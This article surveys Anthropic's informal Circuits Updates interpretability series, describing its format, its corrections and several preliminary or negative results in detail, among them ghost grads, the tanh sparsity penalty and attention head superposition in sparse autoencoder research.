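# Anthropic's Circuits Updates: publishing preliminary and negative results in interpretability research

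## What the Circuits Updates are and what they contain

Circuits Updates is a series of informal research pages by the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The team works in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Since May 2023, it has used the series to publish results that are too small or too preliminary for a paper. These include half-finished experiments, training recipes, open questions, and negative results, where a method failed or an expected effect did not appear. Each dated page is an issue, and each titled, signed item in it is a note.

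The first issue, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), begins with a preface that the team has barely changed since. In it, the team explains that some notes belong to emerging lines of research on which it expects to publish more within months. Others are minor points that it wants to share because "we're unlikely to ever write a paper about them". The team asks readers not to hold any of it to the standard of a finished paper, but to treat it like early work that a colleague briefly describes at a lab meeting. It also warns at the foot of the page that "Mistakes are very possible!"

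That issue has clear examples of both sorts of content. Trenton Bricken and six co-authors wrote that ad hoc experiments on real models had given interesting but inconclusive results, and that they would now build the infrastructure to try a method called dictionary learning systematically. They said the work might also turn them against the method. The full paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, came out that October. At the other extreme, a two-sentence note reports that a small model's data points sometimes lay on two circles of different sizes. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah thought this was probably a quirk of optimisation in two dimensions.

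### Where the format came from

The informal tone predates the Circuits Updates. From March 2020 to April 2021, the online journal Distill ran the Circuits thread, a set of connected articles that tried to reverse-engineer vision models. Distill's editors put the journal on hiatus in July 2021. Anthropic launched a successor, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that December, and the team names the Distill project as its inspiration on the home page. The new thread's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), studied language models of two layers or fewer.

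The team also posted rough recorded talks on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos* page. It asked viewers to treat them like talks on early results at a research group meeting and warned that "errors are very possible". The 2023 preface plainly derives from that request. The team left the first couple of videos online, labeled as superseded by a more polished paper, and later treated outdated notes the same way.

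### The parts of an issue

Notes take up most of the space and vary widely. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* has a catalogue of features, patterns that seem to stand for single concepts, which four researchers found in an eight-layer model while looking for safety-relevant ones. They suggest reading the labels like a biologist's field notes. In the April 2024 issue, five researchers gave their current training recipe, including the learning rate and batch size, and admitted that they had not tested every choice separately. The same issue has an essay by Henighan on caloric, the weightless fluid by which scientists once explained heat. Caloric does not exist, but Sadi Carnot used the idea to work out principles of heat engines that still hold. Henighan hopes the team's working hypotheses will prove as useful if they turn out to be wrong.

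Some notes re-examine the team's earlier papers. In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, four researchers tried to reproduce a result from the 2021 paper on small language models and found it unexpectedly sensitive to details of training. Another note in that issue follows up on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published ten weeks earlier, which had shown that when certain features activated, the text was usually about brain science, transit infrastructure or tourist attractions. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tested the reverse, whether text on each topic activated the corresponding feature. They had Claude rate 160,000 snippets for relevance to each topic, and spot-checked the ratings by hand. Mostly the features did not activate, even on the snippets with the highest ratings, which substantially qualifies the paper's best-known examples. The researchers suspect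 that several features cover a topic jointly, though they could not fully explain the gaps that way.

The Updates have also included recurring items besides the research notes. In January 2024 Anthropic published a list called "Random Open Problems", with a deliberately low bar for inclusion. One request was for a toy model that demonstrably stores information in a different way from the one the team believed in. Three months later, four authors fully described a new training objective, reported that a brief trial on a one-layer model gave features about as good as the usual ones, and invited others to develop the idea. The May 2023 and January 2024 issues included a digest of comments on the Thread's papers, with remarks that had arrived long after publication and that readers would otherwise have missed.

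The early issues included long reviews of other groups' work, some of them critical. In the first issue, the team welcomed a method for having one language model explain another's neurons, but questioned whether safety audits should depend on trusting an AI model. The reviews sometimes covered questions that the team was also testing in its own experiments. In April 2024, Anthropic summarised Wes Gurnee's work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers use to extract features. Gurnee found that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's approximation of them disturbed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. Jack Lindsey examined the same concern in that issue by switching off or doubling individual features and comparing the damage with that from other changes of similar size. He concluded that models do respond to features more than chance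 would predict.

The updates also included hiring news. In April 2024 the team had 17 members and estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, so the team made up about a third of mechanistic interpretability at the time. With that share of the field, even its remarks at a lab meeting were bound to have more influence than most researchers'.

Chris Olah, Josh Batson and Shan Carter edited the first issue as a whole. By July 2024 each note had its own "edited by" credit. The editors are the writers' colleagues and sometimes their co-authors; Batson edited the note on feature activation that he had helped to write. The credit therefore indicates that someone on the team went over the text, but it is no substitute for outside review. Outsiders have also influenced notes after publication. Ten days after the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) appeared, the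 team added a dated line to a note on how to initialise autoencoders, thanking the researcher Lee Sharkey for pointing out earlier work on the same idea.

### Size and frequency

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists 19 issues up to June 2026. Anthropic has since published at least one more, the October issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026).

| Year | Issues | Months | Notes per issue (selected issues) |
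|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | May, July | 8 in May |
| 2024 | 8 | January to April, June to September | 9 in January, 8 in April, 5 in July |
| 2025 | 7 | January, April, July to November | 1 in August, September and November; 2 in October |
| 2026 | at least 3 | May, June, October | 1 in each |

The team has never kept to a strict schedule. Six months passed between the second issue and the third. The prefaces to the August *Circuits Updates* (2025) and the September *Circuits Updates* (2025) both begin "In these monthly updates", but the phrase was gone by October, and another six-month gap followed the November issue. The rest of the preface has not changed, so it still refers to "a number of developing ideas" even when the page contains only one note.

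The notes vary in length and depth. One from August 2025 examines a single prompt, in which Claude, told to be a preschool student, declined to give the square root of 27 and suggested playing with blocks. The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is closer to a short paper. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user meant harm. The issue considers three explanations in turn and traces much of the effect to one feature connected with refusing and redirecting. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

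Two of the three known issues from 2026 summarise work that is available at greater length elsewhere. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces autoencoders trained on the average of a whole conversational turn, and points to a full paper. In October Anthropic described an improved tool for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers, with the experiments in a post on the forum LessWrong and the code released separately. These summaries depart from the purpose in the preface, since many of the early notes were all that the team ever meant to write. The May issue is closer to those early notes. It reports a small experiment on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour, which produced a modest improvement, and describes the problem as "far from solved".

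Meanwhile, longer unfinished work had moved to its own pages. From October 2024 the feed has separate entries labelled "preliminary note". They include one comparing methods for detecting harmful text and one on crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that looks for features shared between layers or between models. The team had already put informal essays on separate pages, and now it did the same with early experimental results. Other material goes to a different site. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on 23 November, even though it came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, like the June and October notes in the Updates. The team's plans were a note in the January 2024 issue, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, had its own page.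 It explains a shift towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Counting issues and notes has therefore become a poor way to measure how much unfinished work Anthropic publishes.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many of the notes, including one on a training method called ghost grads, are written for readers who already know something about sparse autoencoders and their faults. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that seems to stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually picture it as a direction in the space of all possible activations, and the further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. This definition is loose. In May 2023 the team conceded that "we don't really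 know what a 'feature' is", although its whole research programme rested on the idea.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. The team explains this with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature is rarely active, overlapping features seldom interfere with each other, so the network can store more of them. This remains a hypothesis. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples in vision models, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

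If features do overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Training one is a form of dictionary learning. With x for the activations, the basic version is:

```
f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i
```

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activations x by a matrix of weights W_e, adds a constant b_e for each feature, and applies ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The result f has one entry per feature, usually far more entries than x has; by April 2024 Anthropic was training SAEs with millions of features. The decoder, in the second line, adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength, to give x̂, an approximation of x. Training reduces the loss in the third line. The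 squared error is smaller when the approximation is closer, while the sum, known as the L1 penalty, increases with activation and so pushes training towards using few features. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. In the team's tests on a one-layer model, with 131,072 features available, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features from about 100 to 20 and raised the normalised error from 3% to 13%.

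Halving every f_i and doubling the decoder's weights would halve the penalty without changing x̂. *Towards Monosemanticity* prevented this by fixing the length of each feature's decoder direction at one. In April 2024 the team instead let the lengths vary and multiplied each f_i in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. The team considered this the most important change in its new recipe.

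The team wanted features that people can understand and that matter to the model. It had no agreed measure of this, so it used the loss as a proxy, and said that the two were imperfectly connected and that the connection might break down at scale. An SAE's loss can therefore fall without its features getting any better.

A feature can become dead if training pushes its weights so far that the encoder's sum is negative for every input. ReLU then always outputs zero, so small changes to the weights don't affect the loss. Training relies on those effects to adjust the weights, so the feature gets no signal to recover. It still uses computing power but contributes nothing. In January 2024 Anthropic reported that more than half the features in a very large SAE could easily be dead, even with its existing remedy of resampling them. With the April recipe the share was below 1%, counting a feature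 as dead if it had not activated for 10 million samples.

The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that active features come out weaker than they should. In the simplest case, the input is one feature with true strength a and a decoder direction of length one. The SAE's activation f then minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. With λ at 5, the team's default, a true strength of 10 becomes 7.5, and anything below 2.5 becomes zero. The penalty is meant to remove weak activations, but it also reduces strong ones by the same amount. In April 2024 the team still listed shrinkage among the things to improve. One of the alternative penalties it tried used the tanh function, which levels off as activations grow and so puts little further pressure on strong features.

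## Ghost grads: a training method proposed, tested by others and dropped

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic resampled dead features, giving them new weights at intervals during training. The new weights were aimed at inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. In the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed a continuous alternative called ghost grads, short for ghost gradients. The team withdrew the method two months later, by which time other researchers were already using it.

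### How ghost grads work

A gradient tells training which way to adjust each weight, and dead features have none. Ghost grads supply an artificial one through an extra term in the loss. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute r = x − x̂, the part of the activations that it failed to rebuild.
2. Find every feature that has not activated for 2 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.
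3. Run the SAE again with only those features, using the exponential function in place of ReLU. Call their combined output g.
4. Scale g to half the length of r.
5. Take the squared distance between the scaled g and r, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

In symbols:

```
ghost loss = β ‖α g − r‖²
α = ‖r‖ / (2‖g‖)
β = ‖r‖² / ‖α g − r‖²
```

Training treats α and β as constants. The ghost loss therefore always has the same value as the ordinary error, and only its gradient affects what the model learns.

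Suppose that r is (6, 8), which has length 10, and that the only dead feature has an encoder sum of −3 and a decoder direction of (1, 0). ReLU would turn −3 into zero, but the exponential turns it into about 0.05, so g is (0.05, 0). Scaling g to length 5 gives (5, 0). The gap between that and r is (1, 8), which has a squared length of 65. Multiplying by β raises this to 100 to match the ordinary error. Training can narrow the gap by raising the encoder sum, since a stronger activation would move the first coordinate from 5 towards 6. It can also turn the decoder direction towards the second coordinate, where most of the error lies. After enough steps, the encoder sum may rise above zero for some inputs, so that the feature is alive again and points towards something the SAE had missed.

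The exponential works here because its output is always positive and rises with the encoder sum, so the gradient never vanishes. Scaling the output to half the length of r leaves it room to grow. But the gradient increases a lone dead feature's output only if the feature's decoder direction is within 60 degrees of r. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is usually close to 90 degrees away, so the decoder has to turn toward r first.

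Jermyn and Templeton reported that SAEs trained this way had very few dead features, often none, and did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. The second pass roughly doubled the compute, but they argued that the method could still reduce total compute because so many features died in very large SAEs despite resampling. Ghost grads break even if half the features would otherwise die, because an SAE half the size with no dead features has the same number of live features and, after doubling, takes the same compute.

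### Early users and a helpful bug

Outside researchers quickly took up the method. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released 12 SAEs for a small, much-studied language model on 2 February, about a week after Bloom heard of ghost grads. Training one SAE took three hours, for 25,000 features and 300 million tokens, where it had recently taken 20 hours for 50,000 features and a billion tokens. Bloom gave ghost grads much of the credit.

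By the next day someone had found a mistake in the code, which applied ReLU before the exponential. ReLU gives zero for a dead feature, so the exponential was one whatever the encoder sum, and the encoder still got no gradient. Bloom ran new experiments and corrected the post. The later layers had few dead features because the new SAEs were smaller, though a correct version of ghost grads did reduce the number. The model card for the release, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, still says only "To avoid dead neurons, we use ghost gradients."

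A volunteer also added support for ghost grads to the open-source dictionary_learning code. The method was easy to get wrong. *A note on ghost grads*, an unsigned explainer, describes a different error, in which a couple of independent implementations added the decoder's constant b_d to the dead features' output before comparing it with r.

In the February issue, Tom Conerly of Anthropic disclosed that his team had also made a mistake. A bug had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so ghost grads had acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly also reported that ghost grads were a big improvement on one-layer models, but that initial experiments showed little difference on larger ones. The January note had not included this limit, and its argument about compute depended on very large SAEs. Conerly added that the team did not really understand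 when or why the method helped, and expected that there were better ways to handle dying features.

### The withdrawal

The February issue also listed several other training suggestions, including setting beta1 to 0 in Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. Adam normally smooths each update by averaging in earlier gradients, and beta1 sets how much of the old average to keep. A value of 0.9 keeps 90% of it, while 0 makes Adam use only the current gradient.

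In March, four members of the team reported that, after other changes and bug fixes, several earlier suggestions no longer gave meaningful improvements. These included ghost grads and the advice on beta1 and on pruning, which generally means removing unneeded parts of a network. Anthropic maintained that the suggestions had improved the process it used at the time. It was still vetting the changes that had superseded them, so it had not yet told readers what to use instead.

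The team also put a correction notice on the January note: "Our views on ghost grads have changed. See the March 2024 update." The same notice now appears above Conerly's bug report, and a similar one about "Beta1 and Pruning" appears on the February suggestions. All three notes otherwise remain in place, including the January title, "Ghost Grads: An improvement on resampling". The notices are undated and include no explanation of how the team's views changed. Anyone who follows the January notice straight to the March update will miss the February disclosure of the bug.

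In April, Anthropic published a replacement recipe that used neither ghost grads nor resampling, because the team had seen no improvement in loss from either and fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. The recipe probably works by keeping features from dying. In February, three of the researchers had blamed the sparsity penalty for killing features before they learned a useful direction. The April recipe starts the penalty at zero and raises it over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 steps at the default length, which gives features some time to learn one. The team had not tested every choice separately, so it is unclear which change made ghost grads unnecessary.

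The April note also explains that, when choosing between methods, the team generally looked for changes that consistently cut the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the setup at about the same loss. Ghost grads now did neither, and they took a lot of compute.

### Google DeepMind's tests

On 19 April 2024, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported an independent test of ghost grads by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, on models ranging from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters. Rajamanoharan replaced a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened for a given number of active features. Ghost grads beat training with no remedy for dead features but typically did worse than resampling. This does not flatly contradict the January note, which used a different comparison, between SAEs with equal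 numbers of live features.

Rajamanoharan then differentiated the ghost loss and found a likely reason. The method scales the combined output of all the dead features to a fixed length, so each feature supplies more of that length when fewer are dead. The lone dead feature in the example above supplies all 5 units, whereas each of a hundred identical ones would supply 0.05. A feature therefore gets a far larger update when few others are dead, even though the update it needs doesn't depend on the others. Rajamanoharan corrected for this by multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of features that are dead, which is 0.1 if 10% are dead. With this change, ghost grads performed about as well as resampling, particularly for SAEs with 20 to 100 active features.

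The same flaw may explain why Anthropic's bug helped. Google DeepMind also got better results with the original loss when it treated every feature as dead at the start, and results kept improving as it extended this phase to 100,000 steps. With the corrected loss, the length of the phase hardly mattered. Rajamanoharan conjectured that marking every feature as dead had shrunk the oversized updates, much as the fix does. Anthropic had published the bug's effect without an explanation, and a researcher outside the company proposed this plausible one within about two months.

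Training also occasionally diverged in the tests when a supposedly dead feature fired strongly, because the exponential turns an encoder sum of 20 into about 485 million. Capping the exponential at one for positive sums stopped this. The overhead was lower than Anthropic had estimated. Each update took 50% longer, but whole training runs took only about 25% longer or less, since much of the time was spent handling data. DeepMind still saw no compelling reason to give up resampling.

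Rajamanoharan also tested three of the February suggestions. Letting decoder directions have a length below one made no difference. Leaving out the pre-encoder bias, a constant that some SAEs subtract from the activations before encoding them, made no difference or did slight harm. Setting beta1 to 0 sometimes helped and never hurt, so Google DeepMind made it the default and adopted none of the other suggestions. Anthropic had already withdrawn its advice on beta1 and listed 0.9 in the April recipe, but it had found only that the setting no longer mattered in its own setup, which is compatible with DeepMind's result. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a later DeepMind paper, again used 0 and reported that values below 0.9 gave slightly better results with a newer type of SAE.

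### After the withdrawal

Anthropic's low rate of dead features did not hold in larger SAEs. In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the April method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model than those in the April note's table of results. About 2% of features were dead in an SAE with 1 million features, 35% in one with 4 million and 65% in one with 34 million. Dead features, the problem ghost grads were meant to solve, were common again at the sizes where Anthropic had expected in its January note that ghost grads would help.

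A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) published a remedy based on the same idea in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They added a loss that trains a limited number of dead features to model the reconstruction error. They also initialized each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction, as Anthropic had in April. Up to 90% of features died without any remedy, but only 7% did in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features. Their SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features and need no L1 penalty, unlike Anthropic's, so the 7% is only loosely comparable with Anthropic's 65%.

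Anthropic returned to an extra loss term in January 2025. The new term applies a small penalty to any feature that doesn't fire on a given input, and it doesn't require identifying dead features first. Anthropic called it "extremely helpful in reducing dead features".

Extra losses of this general kind are now routine. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that every major public SAE recipe its authors know of includes one or an equivalent, and it counts Anthropic's 2023 method as an equivalent. When its own extra loss was switched off, 61% to 83% of the features in standard SAEs died, depending on the layer. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, adding such a loss cut the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. Anthropic's March verdict was therefore right about its own training setup at the time, but wrong if read as a general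 claim that dead features no longer needed a special loss.

Early publication helped DeepMind find a flaw in ghost grads and a one-line fix in under three months, and the basic idea proved sound. The drawbacks mostly affected people outside Anthropic. Bloom had to rerun experiments and correct a public post, volunteers wrote and debugged code for a method that Anthropic soon stopped using, and DeepMind's improvements appeared after Anthropic had moved on. Some of that work would have been useful anyway, since the later remedies resemble ghost grads.

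Later papers also continued to draw on the original versions. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), a study of vision models posted nine months after the withdrawal, included ghost grads among six training choices to compare and described the method as an improvement on resampling. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) cites Jermyn and Templeton's note for a loss it calls "Ghost Grad", though it had modified the method and its version did keep features alive. In August 2025, *Resurrecting the Salmon* set beta1 to 0 and credited DeepMind's paper, which was not the original source of the setting. Nothing suggests that this did any harm, but researchers who find the setting through a later paper have no reason to visit the February 2024 page where Anthropic posted its correction.

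## Failed approaches, and one that later worked

Anthropic dropped ghost grads only after publishing them, but other notes in the Circuits Updates describe work that had already failed. In July 2023 the team withdrew an interpretation, although the experiment behind it was still valid. In February 2024 it described a method that gave bad results, and in April 2025 an explanation that didn't identify the underlying cause. How long such a note stays true depends on the kind of failure. A method that fails in one setup may work in another, as the February 2024 method later did.

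### The tanh penalty

Anthropic's Adam Jermyn and three colleagues had come to believe that shrinkage under the L1 penalty was part of the reason their SAEs preserved less of a language model's performance than they had hoped. They replaced L1 with a penalty based on the tanh function. For a feature with activation x, it is:

```
(A/B) tanh(Bx)
```

During training, the slope of the penalty determines how hard it pushes an activation down. The slope of L1 is constant, while the slope of the new penalty is A(1 − tanh²(Bx)), which falls towards zero as x grows. With A and B both set to 1, the two compare as follows:

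| Activation x | Slope of L1 | Slope of tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0002 |

A barely active feature therefore gets almost the same push towards zero as before, and a strong one gets almost none. In the simple case from the first section, where L1 reduced a true strength of 10 to 7.5, the tanh penalty with the same λ leaves it at almost exactly 10 and still reduces a true strength of 2 to zero. Since the penalty for any one feature can never exceed A/B, the total penalty is close to a count of the active features, which is the number researchers want to keep low.

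The method worked on the usual measures. For a given number of active features, the new SAEs preserved more of the model's performance, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to features that were active very often, some more than 10% of the time. The team could not eliminate these features by varying A and B over a wide range or by trying several small changes to the architecture.

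The researchers had one theory, that L1 needs to penalise strong activations to work. If the simplest version of this were true, a large enough tanh penalty would have eliminated the frequent features too, but it did not. They "put this direction to one side" and wrote that the tanh approach no longer seemed promising. They still thought some other modified penalty might fix shrinkage, and recommended work by Wright and Sharkey, who had fine-tuned some of an SAE's weights with no sparsity penalty.

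This negative result was useful even to people with no interest in tanh, because the metrics improved while the features got worse. It suggests that numerical proxies for quality, such as the training loss, are least reliable when researchers change the penalty.

### The reversal

By August 2024, researchers outside Anthropic had proposed several new kinds of SAE that reduced shrinkage. Anthropic could not tell whether they were real improvements, for the same reason that tanh had looked good at first, so it built automatic interpretability tests judged by Claude 3 Haiku. In one test, Claude sees examples of text that activate a feature, then must pick which of two nearly identical sentences also activates it. In another, Claude sees examples for two features and must match a new snippet to one of them.

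The team compared six kinds of SAE, most of them with about 260,000 features. The newer kinds all beat the standard one by similar amounts. In a short paragraph at the end of the write-up, the team reported that the problem with tanh had gone away. SAEs trained with it now had about as many frequently active features as the other new kinds, and those features were about as easy to interpret.

The team's best guess was that its April training recipe had made the difference. The recipe had changed several things at once, and the team had run no ablations (experiments that undo one change at a time), so the cause remains unknown.

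The tests are weaker evidence than they look, since the researchers chose their measures partly because scores improved along with the loss on standard SAEs. Measures chosen this way may not reliably detect when a method improves the scores but makes the features worse. But the number of frequently active features, the original complaint about tanh, doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, and it had dropped to an acceptable level.

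### The January 2025 recipe

In January 2025 Anthropic published a new recipe as a starting point for outside groups, with tanh as its sparsity penalty. Writing s for the encoder's sum, θ for a threshold that each feature learns, and d for the length of the feature's decoder direction, the main parts are:

```
f_i = s_i if s_i > θ_i, otherwise 0
sparsity penalty = λ Σ tanh(4 f_i d_i)
```

The first line is the JumpReLU activation function, which the team took from Google DeepMind's *Jumping Ahead*. It sets weak activations to zero and passes strong ones through unchanged. DeepMind used a different penalty. Anthropic chose 4 as the factor inside the tanh, so a feature whose strength (f_i d_i) is 0.5 incurs 96% of the maximum penalty, and the sum is close to a count of active features.

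JumpReLU is hard to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing, so the threshold gets no gradient. DeepMind estimated a gradient for activations near the threshold and used it to adjust only the thresholds, while Anthropic used it to adjust all the weights. Anthropic also started training with roughly 10,000 features active on each input and raised the penalty from zero over the whole run, instead of only at the start as in the April recipe. The team believed that starting with so many active features helped prevent dead ones, but said it had not extensively ablated its choices. It also gave inconsistent values for λ, "around 10" in one paragraph and a default of 20 in another.

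The first version of the page contained a worse mistake. Its instructions were to draw the decoder's starting weights from between −1/n and 1/n, where n is the number of input activations. The correct limits are −1/√n and 1/√n. For n = 4,096, the original formula makes the starting weights 64 times too small. In an ordinary SAE the encoder's would be too, because the recipe copies them from the decoder. Anthropic corrected the formula and added a notice that gives both versions. The notice is undated, but it is much more helpful than the one on ghost grads because readers can see at once whether the error affects their code.

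Two months later, the team used tanh in one of its major papers, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), to train sparse replacements for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features. They found that JumpReLU and tanh together modestly outperformed the alternatives on error and number of active features, but suspected that other combinations could do about as well.

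Evidence from outside Anthropic came later in 2025, in a LessWrong post titled *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. According to the post, most people had ignored the recipe because it came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. The post's author had found DeepMind's version very hard to train. It needed about 2 billion tokens, and for roughly the first billion the number of active features hardly responded to the penalty. With Anthropic's version, the number responded straight away, and the method also worked on toy problems. The author added it to SAELens, a widely used open-source library. This supports the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of tanh.

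Meanwhile, the team had begun to doubt that frequently active features were a fault. In April 2025, Anthropic's Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten most frequently active features in the 30-million-feature replacement for Haiku. The team had often assumed that such features were noise, but Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of them, many related to grammar or how the model splits up text. Within days they added a dated note thanking Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for pointing out two recent papers on the subject. Some of the features that counted against tanh in February 2024 may have had similar roles, but the two setups differ too much to tell without repeating the original experiment.

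An archived copy of the February 2024 issue, which contains the original tanh note, mentions none of this. The copy dates from 29 November 2025, 15 months after the reversal, and has correction notices about ghost grads, beta1 and pruning, but none about tanh. The note's conclusion is still that the approach no longer seems promising. The other notices make this more misleading, because they give the impression that the team has reviewed the page and still agrees with the rest.

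### Digit-recognition networks

The tanh SAEs had good scores but unreadable features. An earlier project had the opposite problem. Before applying dictionary learning to language models, the team tried it on very small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, expecting these to be easier. A network with no hidden layer is simple to understand because each pixel counts for or against each digit, but adding even one hidden layer makes the neurons inscrutable.

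Anthropic described the attempt in January 2024. The researchers tried several dictionary-learning algorithms on networks with one to three layers and 16 to 64 neurons per layer. Many of the features were easy to interpret. Each of these corresponded to one way of drawing a digit and raised the network's score for that digit, so zero, for example, might have several features. The researchers had thought they might find parts of digits, such as lines and loops, but saw only whole templates.

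Templates would suit superposition well. An image shows only one digit, so two templates rarely need to be active together and can overlap with little interference. But the same features would appear if the algorithm had merely grouped similar images, and the researchers could not rule this out. They had hoped to find an "elbow", a point beyond which extra features stopped reducing the error by much, since that would suggest a natural number of features. They found no elbow, and a low error required either about as many features as there were images or many features active on each image.

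The team had seen a clearer signal on artificial data, in an experiment reported in the May 2023 issue. Researchers built data from a known number of sparse features, compressed it into 32 dimensions, and measured how much information it took to describe each solution. The best trade-off between information and error came when the number of learned features matched the true number. They wrote that a similar result in real data would be significant evidence for real features. The elbow test, which was related, found no such evidence in the digit networks.

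The MNIST note therefore describes a lack of evidence more than a broken method. The authors' language-model work had also found features that people could interpret, but no clear sign that they were the model's true units or that the list was complete. They left open whether features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction". The note appeared three months after the team published *Towards Monosemanticity*, so readers learned of the first, unsuccessful test after the successful one.

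### Attention head superposition

Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Each head determines which tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. In May 2023, Anthropic's Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed that models might spread one such operation over several heads, as models are thought to spread features over neurons. If so, studying heads one at a time could mislead researchers.

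Their evidence came from small one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain patterns were unusually common. For example, if 0 has appeared earlier, a current token of 1 is followed by 4, and a current token of 2 is followed by 5. A head that attends to the 0 copies the same information in both cases, so its output alone doesn't determine whether the model should predict 4 or 5. When there were more of these conflicting patterns than heads, the models used at least two heads for each pattern, and the researchers took this for superposition.

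Two months later they had a simpler explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes an algorithm with which just two heads can handle a large number of such patterns perfectly:

1. The first head attends to the current token and raises the score of whatever would complete the pattern, such as 4 after 1.
2. The second head looks for 0. If it is there, the head attends to it and contributes nothing.
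3. If 0 is missing, the second head attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added.

Suppose the first head adds 10 to the score for 4. If 0 has appeared, the 10 remains and the model predicts 4. Otherwise the second head subtracts 10, and all tokens are equally likely again. Together the two heads implement an if-then rule, without many operations having to share a few heads. Trained models divided the work less neatly, with each head handling some of the patterns, but the researchers "no longer feel certain" that superposition was the right description. They also acknowledged that they had not understood the model's algorithm when they wrote the first note.

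The measurements from May were still correct, and only the interpretation had been abandoned. By then the idea had also drawn interest outside Anthropic, where the May note inspired *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on the Alignment Forum. A commenter on the post suggested that Anthropic's mistake was to treat a one-layer attention model as a set of these three-token patterns, which it is not.

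In January 2024 Anthropic returned to the hypothesis with a different toy model. The researchers generated data from five artificial heads and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce it. The model arranged the five in a regular geometric pattern, much like those the team had seen when features share neurons. This happened only if each head copied sparse information. It was a better demonstration than the first because the researchers had built in the five operations, so they knew what the model had to compress. It showed that superposition between heads is possible, but gave no evidence that real language models use it.

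The team then looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) describes a tool with 100,000 features, each of which could draw on any mixture of a layer's heads. When the team restricted each feature to a single head, the tool usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked worse. If every operation belonged to one head, the restriction should have made little difference. However, it may also have made training harder, which would have hurt the results even without superposition. The team calls the findings "significant evidence" in the summary at the top of the page, but only "a moderate update" in the section on this experiment.

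Jermyn and colleagues also reported a failed attempt to train a wide layer with many simple heads to imitate one of the model's attention layers. They hoped that each head would perform one operation. Some did, but the results were messy and the team could not fix the training. They attributed the failure to their setup and thought the approach could probably still work, just as they had left open the possibility of a better sparsity penalty after trying tanh.

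A year later the claim was weaker again. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still suspected that some operations are spread over several heads, but wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" and that it was unclear whether toy models, including Anthropic's, captured anything that happens in real heads. They also described a head that does three unrelated jobs. It measures the width of a line of text, links the two halves of a year such as 1776, and links the pieces of long words. A head can do this without superposition because its output has many dimensions and can keep the jobs apart, so a head that seems confusing is not in itself evidence of superposition.

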